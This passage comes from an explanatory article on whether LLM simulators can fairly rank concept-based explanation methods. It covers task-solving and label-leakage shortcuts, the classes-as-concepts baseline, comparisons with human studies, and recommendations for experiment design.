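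However, the ranking combines prompts with real class names and prompts with codes, and most of the visible differences between methods came from the prompts with codes. With real names, the sparse autoencoder led every other method by only 1.3 to 1.8 points. Of the ten comparisons among the other methods, only ICA's lead over SVD was significant. So the ranking depends heavily on whether the results with codes are sound.

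### Classifying the text instead of simulating the classifier

The simplest prompt describes the task, names the classes and gives a text to classify. It contains no examples, outputs or explanations, so the simulator has almost no information about the explained model. With this prompt, the simulator still matched more than 70% of that model's outputs on several datasets.

Because the classifier was wrong on half of the texts, a simulator that always gave the true label would score only 50%. Let *c* be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and *e* the share of its errors:

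score = (*c* + *e*) / 2

A score of 0.7 means that *c* + *e* = 1.4. Since *c* can't exceed 1, *e* must be at least 0.4, so the simulator matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without having seen any. If it matched only 90% of the correct outputs, it must have matched 50% of the errors.

This is probably because the two models make similar mistakes. If a surgeon's biography is mostly about treating patients in a clinic, both may label it "physician". Balancing the texts stops a simulator from scoring well by predicting the true labels, but a simulator that makes the same mistakes as the classifier can still score well.

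On the IMDB film reviews, the simulators rarely shared the classifier's mistakes. They gave the true label more than 90% of the time, both with the simplest prompt and with global concepts added. They matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the reviews with every kind of prompt. Poché and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the simulators were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's outputs.

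Extra information also left most individual predictions unchanged. Any two kinds of prompt, including the simplest, led to the same answer for 77% to 90% of the texts. Some of the differences may be random, since the paper mentions that repeated runs of baseline prompts sometimes disagreed.

The test with dentists, physicians and surgeons also provides evidence. The table shows the first important concept that the simulator received for "dentist" with each of two methods.

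| Method | Words describing the concept | Effect on "dentist" | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | D.D.S., dentistry, teeth | supports it | 0.712 |
| SVD | scholarship, Ph.D., professor | opposes it | 0.712 |

Poché and colleagues argue that the simulator would have scored better with the first concept if it had been using the explanations. But the first concept may not be more informative, because anyone who sees the label "dentist" already expects words about teeth to count towards it. The SVD concept suggests that this classifier treats academic words as evidence against "dentist", and the same concept counted towards "physician". This pattern is harder to guess and could help predict an error. The equal scores show that the choice of concepts made no difference on average, but they don't show that the simulator ignored a clearly better explanation.

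ConSim's instructions may also have been part of the problem, because they never told the simulator to reproduce another model's outputs. Poché and colleagues tested a prompt that told it to do so even when it disagreed with them, but scores generally fell. Perhaps this was because the new prompt indicated that the simulator should sometimes depart from its own answer, but not when.

### Small gains, and two ways to explain them

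The team compared three kinds of explanation in prompts with real class names: concepts from the sparse autoencoder, word weights from LIME, and rationales (short written justifications of an output). The table shows how each kind changed the scores of four simulators relative to a matching prompt without explanations.

| Simulator | Concepts (three kinds of prompt) | LIME word weights | Rationales |
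|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | significant gain in all three | significant gain | no clear change |
| Gemma-4-12B | significant gain in two | no clear change | no clear change |
| Phi-4 | significant gain in all three | no clear change | no clear change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | significant loss in two | significant loss | significant loss |

For the first three simulators, the gains from concepts were generally one to three points, so the explanations had some effect. Poché and colleagues hypothesize that a simulator's prior knowledge of the task determines most of its predictions and that explanations change only a few. Llama, the weakest of the four, did best with examples alone, which suggests that the extra material made the task harder.

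Small gains could mean that the simulator neglects useful information in the explanations because classifying the text is easier, or that the explanations add little to the information it already has. Poché and colleagues find the first account more plausible because the pattern recurs across three kinds of explanation and three simulators. They don't rule out the second, and it seems to be a serious possibility. A list of dental words explains why the classifier usually recognises dentists, but is little help in predicting which dentists it will mistake for surgeons. Word weights and rationales could have the same weakness. The rationales also came from a separate language model, Qwen3.5-2B, so they may not reflect why the classifier chose its label.

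The clearest gains were on GoEmotions, where the simulators had to separate anger, annoyance and neutral comments, or admiration, approval and caring. The classifier often gets these labels wrong. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a label's cases it finds with the share of its uses of that label that are correct, was 0.541 out of 1. Both accounts fit this result, because when labels overlap, the simulator's own judgment is less useful and there is more to learn about how this classifier separates them.

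The artificial model that Mills and colleagues built for ALMANACS distinguishes the two accounts better. GPT-4 couldn't have known the model's invented rule beforehand, and explanations of the rule helped it a great deal, so a simulator can evidently use an explanation that contains new and relevant information.

The 2026 simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so the results may not hold for larger models. A stronger model might follow an explanation more carefully, but it would probably also classify the texts better without one.

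### When the explanation reveals the hidden classes

ConSim hid the class names to stop the simulator from classifying texts directly. To show what can go wrong, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation method called *classes-as-concepts*, in which each concept is just the name of a class and gives no information about how the classifier recognises that class.

Suppose a classifier sorts biographies into dentists and surgeons, and the prompt calls these classes "Class_0" and "Class_1". The table shows three versions of the global explanation.

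| Explanation | Class_0 | Class_1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | nothing |
| Classes-as-concepts | dentist: highly supportive | surgeon: highly supportive |
| Related words | teeth, D.D.S.: highly supportive | incision, operating room: highly supportive |

Suppose a simulator would match seven of ten outputs if it saw the real class names. With codes and no examples, it has to guess which code means "dentist". A wrong guess reverses all its answers, so it matches either seven outputs or three, and five on average. Classes-as-concepts shows which code is which, so the simulator matches seven. Its accuracy rises by 20 points without any information about how the classifier distinguishes dentists from surgeons.

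When there are only two classes, examples may not reveal which one "Class_0" stands for. If ten of 20 example outputs are errors, reading "Class_0" as "dentist" matches ten of the true professions and reading it as "surgeon" matches the other ten, so the examples fit both readings equally well. With more classes, the errors usually spread over several wrong labels, so the correct reading matches the most examples. Balancing correct and incorrect outputs makes it harder to score well by naming the true class, but it can therefore make a leak more useful.

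In the experiments with codes, classes-as-concepts beat every other method. Qwen scored 13.8 points higher with it than without an explanation, and 2.2 points higher than with the sparse autoencoder. With real names, classes-as-concepts changed the score by only 0.2 points, because the simulator already had the names.

These figures imply that the sparse autoencoder raised accuracy by about 11.6 points when codes replaced the class names, and by at most two points with the real names. Much of the larger gain probably came from working out which class each code stood for. The same is probably true of the gains from anonymised prompts in ConSim, so those gains are weak evidence that the simulator had learned how the classifier works.

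Poché and colleagues point out that removing the class names from the explanations would not be enough, because synonyms and descriptions can reveal the same information. A simulator given "teeth" and "D.D.S." next to "Class_0" will infer that the class is "dentist". This seems hard to prevent without making the explanation less accurate, because a good classifier of dentists probably does respond to words about teeth.

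### What protects the human experiments

Colin and colleagues also balanced correct outputs and errors for huskies and foxes in their human experiments, but they guarded against the task-solving shortcut mainly through their choice of tasks. Fel points out that someone who relies only on prior knowledge will predict the biased husky and wolf classifier badly, and few participants knew anything about the leaves. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about dentists, films and emotions.

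| Possible shortcut | Safeguard for human participants | Position of the LLM simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the input without simulating the model | A biased model for huskies, an unfamiliar task for leaves, and half errors for huskies and foxes | Half errors, but familiar tasks and no deliberately simple bias |
| Decoding hidden class names | Real names, so there was nothing to decode | Some prompts use codes that explanations can reveal |
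| Reading the answer from an explanation of the test input | No explanations during the test | No explanations during the test |

The fox task did less to prevent participants from giving the true label, and those who studied concepts may have just named the animal. They scored near 50%, similar to the simulators on IMDB, where there is direct evidence that the simulators were giving the true label.

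Experimenters can also hide class names from people by using labels that can't be decoded. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw generated graphs of values over time and predicted whether an AI would label each one "Class A" or "Class B". Neither label stood for a familiar category, so no synonym could reveal its meaning. A heatmap marked the part of the graph that supposedly determined the output. The marked part overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group.

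The heatmap stayed visible while people made their predictions. If researchers hid it during the test, the same graphs would suit a simulator that can read images, because knowing the task or the class labels would not help it much.

### Do simulators reach the same conclusions as people?

Even if a simulator avoids both shortcuts, it may rank explanations differently from people. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human study with seven language models. The study compared causal explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe what would have changed the output, on two tasks: one about the alcohol limit for driving and one about the safety of unfamiliar chemicals.

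The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results. All the models agreed with people most on the prediction task and least on confidence ratings. These results are encouraging for simulatability, but they come from only one study, and the models may have seen its materials or results during training.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) repeated adapted versions of five human studies with 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models' results had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the human results, where 1 means the same order. None of the five studies tested concept explanations like those from CRAFT or ConSim.

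One of the five tasks did use biographies from the same collection as ConSim. The models had to give the person's true profession, and they were already so accurate without explanations that explanations could add little. Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main analysis and advise extra caution with text classification.

Another study had taught people to estimate whether someone was over the alcohol limit. Because language models could probably already apply the formula, Kenny and colleagues replaced it with an invented rule about five unnamed features. Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order, with counterfactual explanations most helpful, causal explanations second and no explanation last. A single match is weak evidence because three conditions have only six possible orders. Eight matches exceed the two or three expected from random orders, but they are weaker evidence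 than that comparison suggests because similar models tend to give similar answers.

The simulators were more likely to reproduce a human result when the difference between the human groups was large. This makes them less reliable for comparing concept methods, whose simulatability scores often differ by only a point or two. A better first test would be to compare CRAFT with Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, where the human groups differed by 12 points. If the simulators missed that difference, there would be little reason to trust their rankings of similar methods.

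Newer models don't always agree better with people either. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order exactly in the teaching study, but its correlation with the human order was −0.5 in a study where participants used explanations to improve a classifier. That study also had only three conditions, and the estimate was very uncertain.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well people and language models could predict a language model's answers to altered questions. Both predicted better when they saw the model's explanation of its original answer. The size of the benefit depended on who made the predictions and how the researchers had altered the questions. Explanations also reduced the use of another shortcut, repeating the model's original answer. This effect was larger when that answer was wrong.

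### Recommendations for simulator experiments

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Include more of the explained model's errors than would occur naturally, so that scores depend more on its particular behaviour.
- Include classes-as-concepts or another baseline that measures label leakage.
- Use several simulators, report their results separately and favour the more capable ones.
- Repeat each test with enough samples of texts, and report the size of every difference as well as its statistical significance.
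- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

The first recommendation has a limit when there are only two classes, because a simulator that always chooses the wrong label will score 80% if 80% of the outputs are errors. An even mix of errors and correct outputs is probably safest for such a task.

The last recommendation seems the most important, because it deals with the cause of the task-solving shortcut. Researchers could follow it by training a text classifier with a deliberate bias, as Ribeiro and his co-authors did with snow. For example, the classifier could label any biography that mentions a particular city "dentist". The simulator could then see the real class names, so there would be no codes to reveal, and an explanation that identified the city would give it information it could not have guessed from the names.
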